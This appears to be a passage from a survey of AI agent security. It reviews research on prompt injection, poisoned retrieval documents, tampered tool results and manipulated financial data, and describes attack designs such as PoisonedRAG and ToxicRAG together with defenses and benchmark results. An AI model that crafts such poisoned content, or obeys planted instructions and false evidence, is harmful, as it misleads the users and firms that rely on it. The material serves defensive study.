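Guo and colleagues therefore used very easy tasks, such as answering only "yes" or "no", that a short Python program can grade. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tests it, and uses the grade to revise it within a fixed number of attempts. The trained model then answers the final message several times, and the training makes the answers that passed more likely. This method, called adversarial training, has an advantage over a fixed collection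 of attacks because the attacker has to find stronger messages as the trained model improves.

Some tasks discourage blanket refusal by including harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message says is not confidential. When Guo and colleagues removed these tasks, the model's score for helpfulness in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Its resistance rose slightly, so a developer who measured only resistance would have chosen the less helpful model.

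Paid human attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, succeeded on 36 percent of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 12 percent after it was trained with the full method. The trained model did slightly worse than the original in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

Other researchers vary the examples or the model's internal structure. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two text-processing instructions and runs a Python version of each to produce a pair of answers. The model then learns to favor one answer over the other through preference training. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares ways to mark each token's rank for the model. A developer can put special tokens around each segment, add a learned signal to every token at the input, or supply the signal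 again in the model's intermediate layers. These methods give the model better information about rank, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

This training also gives attackers a reason to target the labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged text will give more weight to anything the surrounding software labels as privileged, including an attacker's text labeled that way by mistake. It cites attacks in which text inside a tool result imitates the formatting of a higher-ranked message. The ranking therefore helps only if the software labels its sources correctly.

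### How a detector works

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that looks for attacks while the agent works. Developers train it on examples of harmless and hostile material, and it labels or scores the content it checks. The surrounding software can then block the content, stop the action or warn the agent's model. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context window, including images and hidden text, and adjusts Claude's behavior when a detector flags something.

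A detector can also check what the agent produces. Guo and colleagues gave a second model the ranking rules and the whole conversation, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 its confidence that the answer had followed the rules. With this check added, the human attackers' success rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

A detector that stops an attack may also stop the user's task. Zhang and colleagues tested one that examines an agent's interactions with its tools. Averaged over ten models, it reduced attack success from 40 to 29 percent, but it also reduced completed user tasks from 57 to 49 percent. For GPT-5, attack success fell by only 4 percentage points and completed tasks by 14, so the model scored better without the detector on the benchmark's combined measure. An input-side detector may also have nothing to find until a malicious tool returns its result, because the tool's description can be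 harmless.

### When the user wants the agent to follow the document

Agents often need to follow instructions that a stranger wrote. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to install a library using its setup guide, which is a page of commands. An agent that treated all such instructions only as information could describe the guide but not follow it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model would be much less useful if it never followed lower-ranked instructions. Their example of a harmless web instruction is a line inviting the reader to click for a basketball score. They still trained the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results, and listed this as something to refine later.

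Supporters of training can reply that a user can trust a document for a limited purpose. When the programmer asks the agent to follow the guide, she gives the guide authority over how to install the library. That authority covers commands that download and configure the library, but not a command that uploads her passwords. The words "by default" in OpenAI's rule allow for this. The narrowing formula fits too, provided that the model understands the programmer's purpose. The guide may settle choices that she left open, but it may not add a new goal.

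The reply seems right but incomplete. People handle documents in much the same way, but in these systems the model has to judge the scope. A hostile guide can stay within its scope by listing a malicious package among the library's requirements, because the programmer asked the agent to install them. Similarly, every honest invoice includes an account for payment, so the accounts agent can't dismiss that line as an intrusion. The firm could sensibly decide that an invoice may set the amount and the due date but never the account. It would have to give the model that rule, because the model can't learn it from the difference between instructions and data.

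### The laboratories that train for this

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to resist planted instructions. Anthropic puts such instructions into simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when they sound urgent or official. Human security researchers then look for attacks that automated testing missed. This work appears to have helped. Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6.

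Neither company relies on training alone. When Anthropic introduced the earlier Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". On its help page for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, Anthropic lists permissions, blocked sites and confirmations for risky actions alongside training and detectors. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the company's reasoning, training, system prompts and classifiers can influence what a model does but can't guarantee it, so the hard limits have to come from the environment where the agent runs.

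OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the others, it uses Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI doesn't expect input filters to catch the more developed attacks because, it writes, spotting a malicious input "becomes the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the context needed to judge.

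## The view that the trouble is false evidence

In the false-lookup case, the accounts agent obeys only the clerk, and the record with the wrong account number contains no instruction. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still pay the fraudster. Some researchers therefore trace the weakness to agents' need to read outside material to decide what to do, because anyone who can change that material can change the decision.

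*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. An agent that handles refunds needs to know about approvals, so it has to determine whether this one is real. A defense that stops the agent from acting on anything in an email would also stop it from acting on genuine approvals. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind treat attacks on an agent's reasoning as a separate category and compare the general problem to a self-driving car that has to recognize manipulated traffic signs.

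The term "prompt injection" sometimes includes false evidence. OpenAI's page on prompt injections gives the example of an email whose misinformation tricks a model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. This broad usage covers both planted instructions and planted falsehoods, although they need different remedies.

### Four properties of a faithful agent

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare agents to compilers in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and it is correct if the resulting program behaves as the source code specifies. Researchers have proved this for CompCert, a C compiler. An agent translates a request in ordinary language into tool calls. Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a set of defenses is complete without first defining what makes that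 translation faithful.

They trace the harm to two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties that an agent would need.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user | A user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent obeys a line in it telling it to forward all files |
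| Data flow integrity | Values passed to tools respect rules about where they came from and where they may go | A planted line in a log file leads the agent to include secret settings in a bug report to a teammate |
| Judgment integrity | Decisions follow from the user's objectives and resist adversarial influence | A paper praises itself, and the agent reviewing it gives too favorable an assessment |
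| Tool integrity | Each component does only what its documentation describes | An image-generating add-on secretly sends the user's login key to an outside server |

Instruction integrity allows for delegation. If a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, its steps count as authorized within that scope.

The false-evidence view corresponds to judgment integrity, which Qu and colleagues call the least developed of the four properties. They found that none of the 11 defense systems they examined guarantees it. Software can keep untrusted text from influencing which tool an agent chooses, but an agent that reviews a paper has to read it.

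### The condition on judgment

Qu and colleagues express judgment integrity as an equation:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's query, *d* is the untrusted data the agent must read to answer it, and *δ* is content an attacker injects. The data with that content applied is *d* ⊕ *δ*. *J* is the agent's decision, such as a score, a ranking or a choice between accepting and rejecting. The equation must hold for every *δ* that is "task-irrelevant", meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would produce.

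Suppose a conference organizer asks an agent to score a paper's technical contribution out of ten. The request is *q*, the paper is *d*, and the agent's score is 5. The author then inserts a sentence, *δ*, claiming that leading experts consider the paper the best in its field. The sentence adds no method, proof or result, so the correct score is unchanged, and an agent that now gives a 7 violates the condition. If the author had added a sound new experiment instead, the correct score might have risen, and the condition would not apply.

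Relevance depends on the query. If the organizer had asked which speaker would draw the largest audience, the same sentence about expert opinion would be evidence, and it would matter whether it was true.

The equation also has to be read loosely, because language models give varying answers to the same question. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had several models review the same papers ten times each. The scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of about half a point on a ten-point scale for GPT-5.5, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With that much variation, *J*(*q*, *d*) will often change from one run to the next, so a practical test has to compare scores over many papers or many runs.

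The main experiment in *Style over Substance?* comes close to such a test, although it rewords papers instead of adding to them. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a cautious version of each of 504 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of papers and the cautious one higher for 6 percent. It would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in the confident version, and 2.8 percent only in the cautious version. GPT-5.5 also favored the confident version, but less strongly, with 20 percent against 8 percent.

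These figures probably overstate what an author could gain by boasting. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and all six models scored them lower. Only two of the six scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, so much of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. A reviewer might also reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of how sure the author is. In addition, an automated check of factual consistency rated the cautious versions somewhat lower than the confident ones.

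### Whether better reasoning is enough

A correct reasoner satisfies the condition by definition, so better reasoning should cure this fault. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficult test in which an attacking model adds a single sentence, meant to be supported by the original material and to leave the correct answer unchanged. In one example, an assistant had correctly found an HTML injection flaw in a piece of code. The attacking model added that a particular memory operation stayed within its bounds, and the assistant then declared the code safe with 98 percent confidence, although the flaw was still there.

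The attacker could try up to ten sentences per question and see the target model's response to each. Across medical questions and code reviews, it overturned an average of 55 percent of initially correct answers from proprietary models and 80 percent of those from open-weight models. When it had to choose one sentence without seeing any responses, its success rate on the medical questions fell from 60 to 37 percent against GPT-5.6-luna and from 48 to 27 percent against GPT-5.6-terra.

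Models trained to reason at length were not consistently safer. On the medical questions, a reasoning version of the small model Phi-4-mini answered 66 percent correctly, and the ordinary version 58 percent. But the attack overturned 81 percent of the reasoning version's correct answers and only 58 percent of the ordinary version's. In code review, the reasoning versions of Phi did slightly better than the ordinary ones. Training that improves accuracy on unaltered questions evidently doesn't always teach a model how much weight to give a true remark.

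Some caution is needed with these rates. The open-weight models identified vulnerable code correctly only 54 percent of the time on a test where guessing would give 50 percent, so many of the "correct" answers that the attacker overturned may have been lucky guesses. In a separate audit of the medical attacks, about 12 percent of the sentences chosen with feedback were judged to contain fabricated facts, so those sentences are a different kind of attack.

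### When the addition is false

A forged account number does not fit the condition well. Let *q* be the clerk's request to pay the supplier, *d* the lookup service's record, and *δ* the substitution of the fraudster's account for the real one. Whether *δ* is task-irrelevant depends on what counts as the ground-truth answer. If that answer is whatever a correct reasoner would conclude from the record, the forgery changes it, so *δ* is relevant to the task and the condition permits the agent to pay the fraudster. If the answer is the supplier's actual account, the forgery leaves it unchanged, and the condition requires the agent to pay the right account. An agent that has only the forged record can't meet that requirement, because it can't know what the right account is.

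Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a result that explains why reasoning can't make up for the missing information. Suppose the lookup service returns the same new account number in two possible worlds. In one, the supplier really has changed banks, and in the other, a fraudster has altered the record. If everything else the agent can observe is also the same, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both worlds. It errs with probability *p* in the fraudulent world, by paying, and with probability 1 − *p* in the honest world, by withholding a legitimate payment. The two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the agent is, so a firm can lower one only by raising the other.

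The theorem applies only where two such worlds exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment has them. A trusted check that gives different results in the two worlds, such as a phone call to the supplier's known number, lets the agent pay in one and refuse in the other.

An agent can fail in two ways that need different remedies. It can be swayed by content that should not affect its answer. Better reasoning can, in principle, fix this. It can also reason correctly from a false fact. To avoid being misled this way, it needs either provenance (a record of where the fact came from and what it passed through) or a second source to check it against.

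The two failures can occur together in peer review. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an agent write papers with invented results and gave them to three reviewing models that saw only the papers and could not run experiments. The reviewers accepted up to 82 percent, depending on how the agent had manipulated the paper, and attempts to detect the fakes did little better than chance. The study used older models. Some of this was poor judgment, since some papers contained faults that a careful reader could find, such as a gap in a proof, and the reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave a passing score. But a well-made table of invented measurements may contain nothing suspicious, and exposing it would take the raw data or a repeat of the experiment. Jiang and colleagues recommend verifying provenance, among other safeguards.

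Fabricated evidence can also make a model misjudge claims it would otherwise get right. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognized 95 percent of a hard set of false claims as misinformation when it saw them alone. Its accuracy was 99 percent in a baseline setting, but fell to 39 percent in the first of five rounds with fabricated evidence and to 25 percent in the last.

### Whether the four properties are jointly sufficient

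Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with all four properties is protected at every stage. They say that at each step an agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction integrity and data flow integrity protect the construction, and tool integrity protects the execution.

The forged account number is a counterexample, at least on the narrower readings of the properties. Suppose a fraudster typed the number into a web form, the lookup service stored it without checking, and the agent then sent the fraudster the money. The payment still traces back to the clerk's request, so instruction integrity holds. The service returned what was in its database, as its documentation describes, so tool integrity holds. The agent drew the correct conclusion from the record, and no secret left the firm.

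The argument of Qu and colleagues has a gap in its step about reasoning. It begins with any untrusted data that distorts a decision, but the condition meant to prevent the distortion covers only task-irrelevant additions, not false facts that bear on the task.

They could reply that data flow integrity covers the case. Their definition requires values in tool calls to respect provenance constraints, and a firm could require account numbers to come from an approved record. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops such a system. It uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where material that should serve only as evidence is allowed to determine a field such as a payment's recipient. In this system, text that an attacker could have written can't fill such a field unless trusted code has validated the value for that field.

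This rule would stop an account number that came only from an invoice. It would also stop the lookup service's number, but only if the firm treats the service as untrusted and has a reliable record to check the number against. The firm may have no such record for a new supplier. If it designates the lookup service as the approved source, the forged number satisfies the rule. Santos-Grueiro explicitly assumes that trusted tools and approvals are correct, so his system enforces a firm's decision about which sources to trust without showing that the decision was right.

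A different formal approach leads to a similar choice. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests whether an attacker can change a protected feature of an agent's action by changing an untrusted observation, while the trusted instruction and the permitted flow of information stay fixed. If the firm lets the lookup reply determine the account, the forgery passes as useful information, but if it doesn't, the agent can't act on a genuine change of bank either.

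Qu and colleagues have a better defense in the compiler analogy. CompCert's proof doesn't guarantee that a program will receive true data. A correctly compiled payroll program will pay the wrong salary if someone enters the wrong salary, and nobody blames the compiler. Similarly, the four properties might ensure that an agent acts faithfully on the evidence it has. That would be valuable, but it is weaker than the claim that the agent's actions match the user's intent, since the clerk intended to pay the supplier.

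### People are deceived too

A skeptic may say that this is ordinary misinformation. A clerk who relied on the same lookup service would have sent the money to the same account, and firms dealt with false invoices long before they had agents. OpenAI makes a related comparison with customer-service staff, who can issue refunds and hear false stories from customers. Employers expect some of these stories to succeed, so they use software to cap refunds. People are also influenced by how information is presented. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when its English seems non-native.

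The objection is correct about the cause. The forged record doesn't exploit anything peculiar to language models, and a firm that replaced its agent with a clerk would still be exposed. But the risk may not be the same size for both. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and agents often work under different conditions from people.

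An agent works faster than a clerk, so a single false record can do more damage. The agent can pay hundreds of invoices before a supplier notices that its money hasn't arrived. But speed also makes it easier for the agent to check every account against a second database, which a busy clerk might skip.

Agents also tend to have standing permission to act, whereas a clerk may need a manager's signature for a large payment. This difference is real in many systems, but it comes from how the firm set up the agent. A payment limit would reduce the loss in either case, but it wouldn't help the agent or the clerk recognize the false number.

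The agent's reliance on a single source is the most important difference, because it creates the conditions for the impossibility result. A clerk may remember that the supplier has always used a local bank, or mention the change to a colleague who knows the owner. The agent has only what its software has put in the context window. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents by falsely telling them that their correct work was faulty, when they had no access to the facts that would have shown otherwise. The agents damaged the work in up to 60 percent of runs. A safeguard based on a live signal reduced the harm by 74 percent in replays of the runs. However, stronger models often damaged the work even after finding evidence that supported it, so an agent needs a second source and also has to give it enough weight.

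A second source need not be expensive. Suppose one changed bank account in a thousand is fraudulent. Paying 18,400 euros based only on the lookup service then carries an expected loss of 18.40 euros, so a five-euro phone call that reliably exposes the fraud is worth making. The second source must be independent, though. If the firm's own supplier list copies its numbers from the lookup service every night, both will show the fraudster's account. Calling the number printed on the invoice is no better if the fraudster wrote the invoice.

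## Whether agents notice false documents and tool results

If false evidence is a weakness in its own right, an agent should make mistakes when someone changes what it reads, even if the change contains no instruction. Researchers have tested this by planting false passages in document collections and by altering the results that tools return. They have also tested two simple remedies, comparing several passages with each other and checking a result again.

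### What a planted document has to do

A false document in an archive has no effect until a search returns it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacker's task into getting the document among the few passages that the search returns for the question (the retrieval condition) and getting the model to give the attacker's answer once the document is in its context window (the generation condition). The chance of success is roughly the chance that the document is retrieved multiplied by the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer.

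The two conditions can conflict. A search will almost always return a text that repeats the question, but such a text gives the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one to match the question and one to state the false answer in the style of an encyclopedia. GPT-4 wrote the second piece, and they tested it by asking a model the question with only that piece as context. If the model didn't give the false answer, GPT-4 rewrote the piece. This took one to three attempts on average. They needed no access to the target's search software or to the model that would answer.

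The researchers chose 100 factual questions for each of three public test collections and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attacker's answer appeared in its responses to 97 percent of questions in Natural Questions (2.68 million texts from Wikipedia), 99 percent in HotpotQA (5.23 million, also from Wikipedia) and 91 percent in MS-MARCO (8.84 million from web pages). Without an attack, the same system answered between 70 and 83 percent of the questions correctly.

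Attacks that met only one condition did worse. On Natural Questions, planting the bare question succeeded 3 percent of the time, although the search returned the planted texts every time. Planting the false statement without the matching piece succeeded only 69 percent of the time because the search returned about half of the planted texts. Zou and colleagues also planted an explicit instruction to give the attacker's answer. The instruction worked for 62 percent of questions, making it less effective than the false statement with its matching piece, partly because the search found it less often.

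The headline rates are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a conflict. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so on HotpotQA the planted texts made up all five retrieved passages, and PaLM 2 had no genuine passage to compare them with. A careful human reader with only those five texts would probably have given the same answer.

### One false document among honest ones

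*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) made the attacker's task harder by allowing only one planted text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that limit but changed the structure of the text's argument. Their text opens with the accepted answer, then describes an invented event that overturned it, and then claims that several authorities now agree on the new answer. For the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the planted text gives Greg Wise as the name in older cast lists, then cites invented, newly catalogued studio contracts that correct the record to Hugh Grant.

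With five retrieved passages and four small models, a single false document that explained why the genuine passages were out of date succeeded for 86 to 91 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent from MS-MARCO. When Lu and colleagues restricted the PoisonedRAG method to one document, which simply contradicted the genuine passages, it succeeded for only 22 to 46 percent. The genuine passages therefore gave considerable protection against simple contradiction, but much less against a document that explained them away as outdated. The explanation may work because it lets the model reconcile all five passages, though Lu and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

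They acknowledge that their retrieval measure counts a search as a hit if it returns any planted document, even one they wrote for a different question. This limit matters because they tested on samples, not the full collections. Each sample contained 100 planted documents, and the Natural Questions sample had only 115 to 127 genuine passages. Nearly half of that sample was false, so it is unsurprising that every search returned at least one planted document.

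The MS-MARCO sample, with 9,139 genuine passages, is more informative. Only 66 percent of searches returned a planted document, and the attack succeeded for 61 to 63 percent of questions. It seems that most failures happened because the search missed the planted documents, and that the attack nearly always succeeded when the search returned one.

The exact figures are unstable. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, and in a separate comparison of search methods, apparently with the same model and settings, the rate on Natural Questions was 71 percent instead of 88. That difference is larger than their attack's lead over the best earlier one. The answering models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use for important work.

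Both studies also assume that the attacker knows the question in advance and can add to the collection. The second assumption is plausible for public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. A company's contract archive is harder to add to, because the attacker would need an insider or would have to send a document that the company files without examining it.

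### When agreement among passages protects

If only one of several passages is false, a system could look for the one that differs from the rest. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors but doesn't write the answer. The encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two vectors shows how far, and in which direction, that passage moved the encoder's internal state. RAGSentinel then subtracts the average of these shifts to remove the effect of the passages' shared topic. The remainder, *z*ᵢ for passage *i*, should mostly reflect what the passage claims.

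RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median *c*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages:

*c* = arg minₓ Σᵢ ‖*x* − *z*ᵢ‖

It scores each passage by its distance from *c* and from its nearest neighbors, discards those with high scores, and gives the answering model at most half of the passages, rounded up.

A median resists extreme values better than an average does. For example, suppose five passages lie on a line instead of in a space with many dimensions, with the honest ones between 0 and 3 and the planted ones all at 100.

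| Planted passages | Positions | Average | Median | The three passages nearest the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0, 1, 2, 3, 100 | 21.2 | 2 | All honest |
| Two of five | 0, 1, 2, 100, 100 | 40.6 | 2 | All honest |
| Three of five | 0, 1, 100, 100, 100 | 60.2 | 100 | All planted |

With one or two planted passages, the median stays among the genuine ones and the filter removes the false material. With three, the median moves to the planted group and the filter removes the two genuine passages. The answering model then receives only false passages, which is worse than using no filter.

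Quan and colleagues prove that the filter passes on only honest passages if two main conditions hold: fewer than half of the retrieved passages are false, and the false ones lie far enough from the honest ones in the encoder's space. They assume the second condition and don't claim that every false statement meets it.

The proof also shows why a bare majority of honest passages is weak protection. If *k'* of *k* passages are false, they can shift the median by up to *k*/(*k* − 2*k'*) times the widest gap between two honest passages. With five passages, that factor is 1.67 if one is false and 5 if two are, so with two false passages the honest ones have to agree far more closely for the guarantee to apply.

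The experiments fit this pattern. With a defense in place and one false passage among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time across three models, three collections and three kinds of attack, compared with 24 to 65 percent without a defense. With two false passages, the rate stayed below 14 percent. With four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, although four of ten is a minority.

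RAGSentinel's filter sometimes removes useful passages too. With no attack under way, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 76 to 61 percent, while Mistral-7B's accuracy on MS-MARCO stayed at 82 percent. RobustRAG, an earlier defense that processes each passage separately and combines the answers, did slightly better than RAGSentinel against the original PoisonedRAG attack with Mistral-7B on MS-MARCO. With the same model on HotpotQA, however, RobustRAG let 30 percent of attacks through, compared with 9 percent for RAGSentinel.

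Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works were only slightly more successful. But they could not query the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave open what an attacker could do with that access.

Agreement between passages is also poor evidence when they are not independent or the facts have changed. Suppose a supplier has moved to a new bank, and the archive holds four old contracts with the old account and one recent letter with the new one. A filter that relies on agreement could discard the letter, which is the only correct passage. An attacker who knows that the search returns five passages needs to plant only three documents to make a majority, and someone who can get one document into an archive can often get three in.

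Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many defenses look for passages that stand out, even though newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the rest of the collection. Of the 135 studies they survey, 42 focus mainly on attacking the collection itself and only 4 on defending it, for example by controlling what enters it or recording where its contents came from. These figures count research papers, not real attacks, but they suggest that most defensive work starts after a false document has entered the collection.

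### A tool call that succeeds and returns the wrong answer

A search returns several passages that a system can compare, but a lookup service or database query usually returns a single result, so the agent has to decide whether to accept it or look further. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested this choice with ToxicBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about tables of data by running code and queries.

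A proxy program between the tool and the agent runs the tool normally, then edits the result before passing it on. The agent receives no error message, and the source table stays intact. Tao and Yin ran each task once with the true result and once with the edited one, so they could attribute a change in the answer to the edit.

In the main example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The table shows that it was Store B, with $450,000, and the tool reports this correctly. The proxy then replaces the name, so the agent reads that Store A had $450,000. The amount is real, so it will pass any test of whether it is positive or within a normal range. A check that finds the highest figure in the revenue column would also return $450,000. To find the mistake, the agent has to check the rows to see which store the figure belongs to.

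The agent in this example is in a better position than the accounts agent with a forged bank record. Only the report of the table is false, so the agent can find the truth with one call to the table itself. If it fails, either it didn't check or the proxy altered the result.

Tao and Yin also multiplied averages and totals by a fixed factor, swapped the labels of treatment and control groups, and supplied outdated descriptions of what a column meant. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks in three frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. The share of tasks it completed fell from 99 percent with true results to 67 percent with altered ones in LangGraph, from 98 to 59 percent in smolagents, and from 92 to 66 percent in AutoGen.

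The drops understate the effect of a false result because some agents never made a call that the proxy could alter. The proxy changed something in only 74 to 86 percent of the runs. In 27 to 53 percent of those runs, depending on the framework, the agents adopted the false answer without checking or remarking on it.

### Differences between models

Tao and Yin also compared three models on a subset of 58 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, averaged over the three frameworks.

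| Model | Numerical tasks, true results | Numerical tasks, altered results | Tasks about labels and meanings, true results | Tasks about labels and meanings, altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99 | 49 | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 78 | 94 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86 | 53 | 100 | 67 |

How well a model does a task is a poor guide to how well it resists false results. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on numerical tasks with true results, but altered results lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 50 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 21. None of the three models in the table was among the strongest available in September 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the leading models would do.

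The framework mattered about as much as the model. On numerical tasks with altered results, GPT-5.4-mini completed 32 percent in LangGraph and 62 percent in smolagents. On tasks about labels and meanings, it completed 79 percent in LangGraph and 46 percent in smolagents. A company therefore can't predict its agent's behavior from the model alone.

Agents ran a relevant check in 67 percent of cases after receiving an outdated description, but in only about 20 percent after receiving a wrong total or a swapped label. They seem to have been least likely to check results that looked like finished answers.

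The tables were synthetic and had only 3 to 12 rows each, so an agent could read a whole table in one call. That makes checking much easier than it would be in a company's sales database, although someone who uses an agent for a large database might give it better tools for checking. Tao and Yin also chose the tasks to cover different kinds of error, so the rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in practice.

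### What a second attempt achieves

Tao and Yin tested whether redoing a task helps, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the same 118 tasks with altered results. A single attempt gave the right answer 89 percent of the time. They then had the agent start over without seeing its first answer and always used the second answer, which was right on every task. When they instead gave the agent its first answer and told it to verify that answer against the source data, it was right 90 percent of the time. Adding a checklist of things to look for raised this to 97 percent.

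The program that graded the answers seems to have scored the verifying agent too low, so its scores don't show that retrying is better than verifying. In a separate evaluation with altered results on 20 tasks, half of them new, the program gave the verifying agent 80 percent, while human reviewers gave it 100 percent, the same as the retry.

The retry's perfect score also depended on the proxy, which altered only the first suitable result in each task, so the second attempt generally received unaltered data. The experiment shows that a retry can repair a fault that occurs once. Retrying took about twice as long as a single attempt, an average of 36 seconds instead of 17.

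Tao and Yin then let the proxy alter later results as well, each with a probability of between 25 and 100 percent. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, the proxy had altered the result of every relevant check, so the agent was checking one false result against another. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring program could identify the correct answer in the evidence for only one of them, so the agents had rarely dismissed good evidence.

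Tao and Yin isolated this effect in a more controlled experiment, using 24 questions about three public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, the largest with 17,379 rows. They warned the agent that tool outputs might be inaccurate, then falsified the number in every form in which the tool reported it. The agent answered all 24 questions incorrectly. They then tested two versions of a second stage, a fresh start and a review of the earlier work, running each twice per question. Both began with a new result for the same query.

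| New result | Correct after a fresh start | Correct after a review |
|---|---|---|
| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| False again | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The agents that received a second false result could still have found the error, because the raw rows and all other queries returned true data. For example, they could have checked an average by asking for the sum and the count. No agent did this in any of the 48 reviews. When the new result was true, and so conflicted with the earlier one, agents then ran a different query in 10 of the 48 reviews. A plausible explanation is that conflicting results prompt agents to investigate further, while they take a repeated wrong number as confirmation.

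A retry would therefore help the accounts agent if the lookup service made a single error, or if an attacker could alter only one reply. It would not help against a false record in the service's database, because the service would return the same number each time. ToxicBench can't show how much a separate source would help because, as Tao and Yin point out, the checks went back to the same files in all 133 tasks they examined for this, including some that combined several tables.

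### Financial advice based on manipulated data

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial advice cited by Tao and Yin, tested whether agents are better at noticing false data when they already know something about the subject. It replayed real conversations between an adviser and ten investors, with 23 turns per investor. Seven models took turns as the adviser, and each could look up market data and news for ten well-known stocks. Each model went through every conversation twice, once with true data and once with manipulated data.

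The main manipulation reversed each stock's risk score on a scale from 1 to 5, so a stock with risk *r* appeared with risk 6 − *r*. Tesla, whose true score was 5, appeared as a 1. An agent that trusted the data would offer it as a safe choice to an investor with a low tolerance for risk, who should hold nothing above 2. Wu and colleagues also adjusted figures such as volatility to match the false scores, added misleading headlines, and inserted a very risky fund with a displayed risk of 1.

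A turn counted as a violation if the agent recommended at least one product above the investor's limit. With manipulated data, 65 to 93 percent of turns were violations, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, had the lowest. No agent explicitly questioned the data's reliability in any of the 1,563 turns with manipulated data, although the larger models' training data presumably included a good deal about how risky Tesla is.

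The increase was smaller than these rates suggest. Even with true data, violations occurred in 46 to 78 percent of turns, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from. Wu and colleagues call the manipulation deliberately extreme, and simply checking the data against a reference list would have detected it every time. But when they moved each risk score by at most one point, monitors that looked for large changes raised no alarm, and unsuitable products still appeared in 94 percent of turns. Misleading headlines also changed the recommendations significantly, even when the numbers were left intact.

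A company relying on the usual quality measure would have missed the problem. That measure compares an agent's ranking of stocks with a single expert ranking used for every investor. A risky stock can rank as highly as a safe one, so the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly while the advice became less suitable.

*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study, tested eight models and again found that none challenged the data. When the agents cited a risk score, they repeated the false value 80 percent of the time. The researchers observe that a good agent is supposed to base its reasoning on what its tools return, and that this habit also leads it to follow manipulated results. Asking the agents to verify their own advice failed because they checked it against the same manipulated data. Tao and Yin's corrupted checks failed for the same reason.

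### Noticing an error and recovering from it

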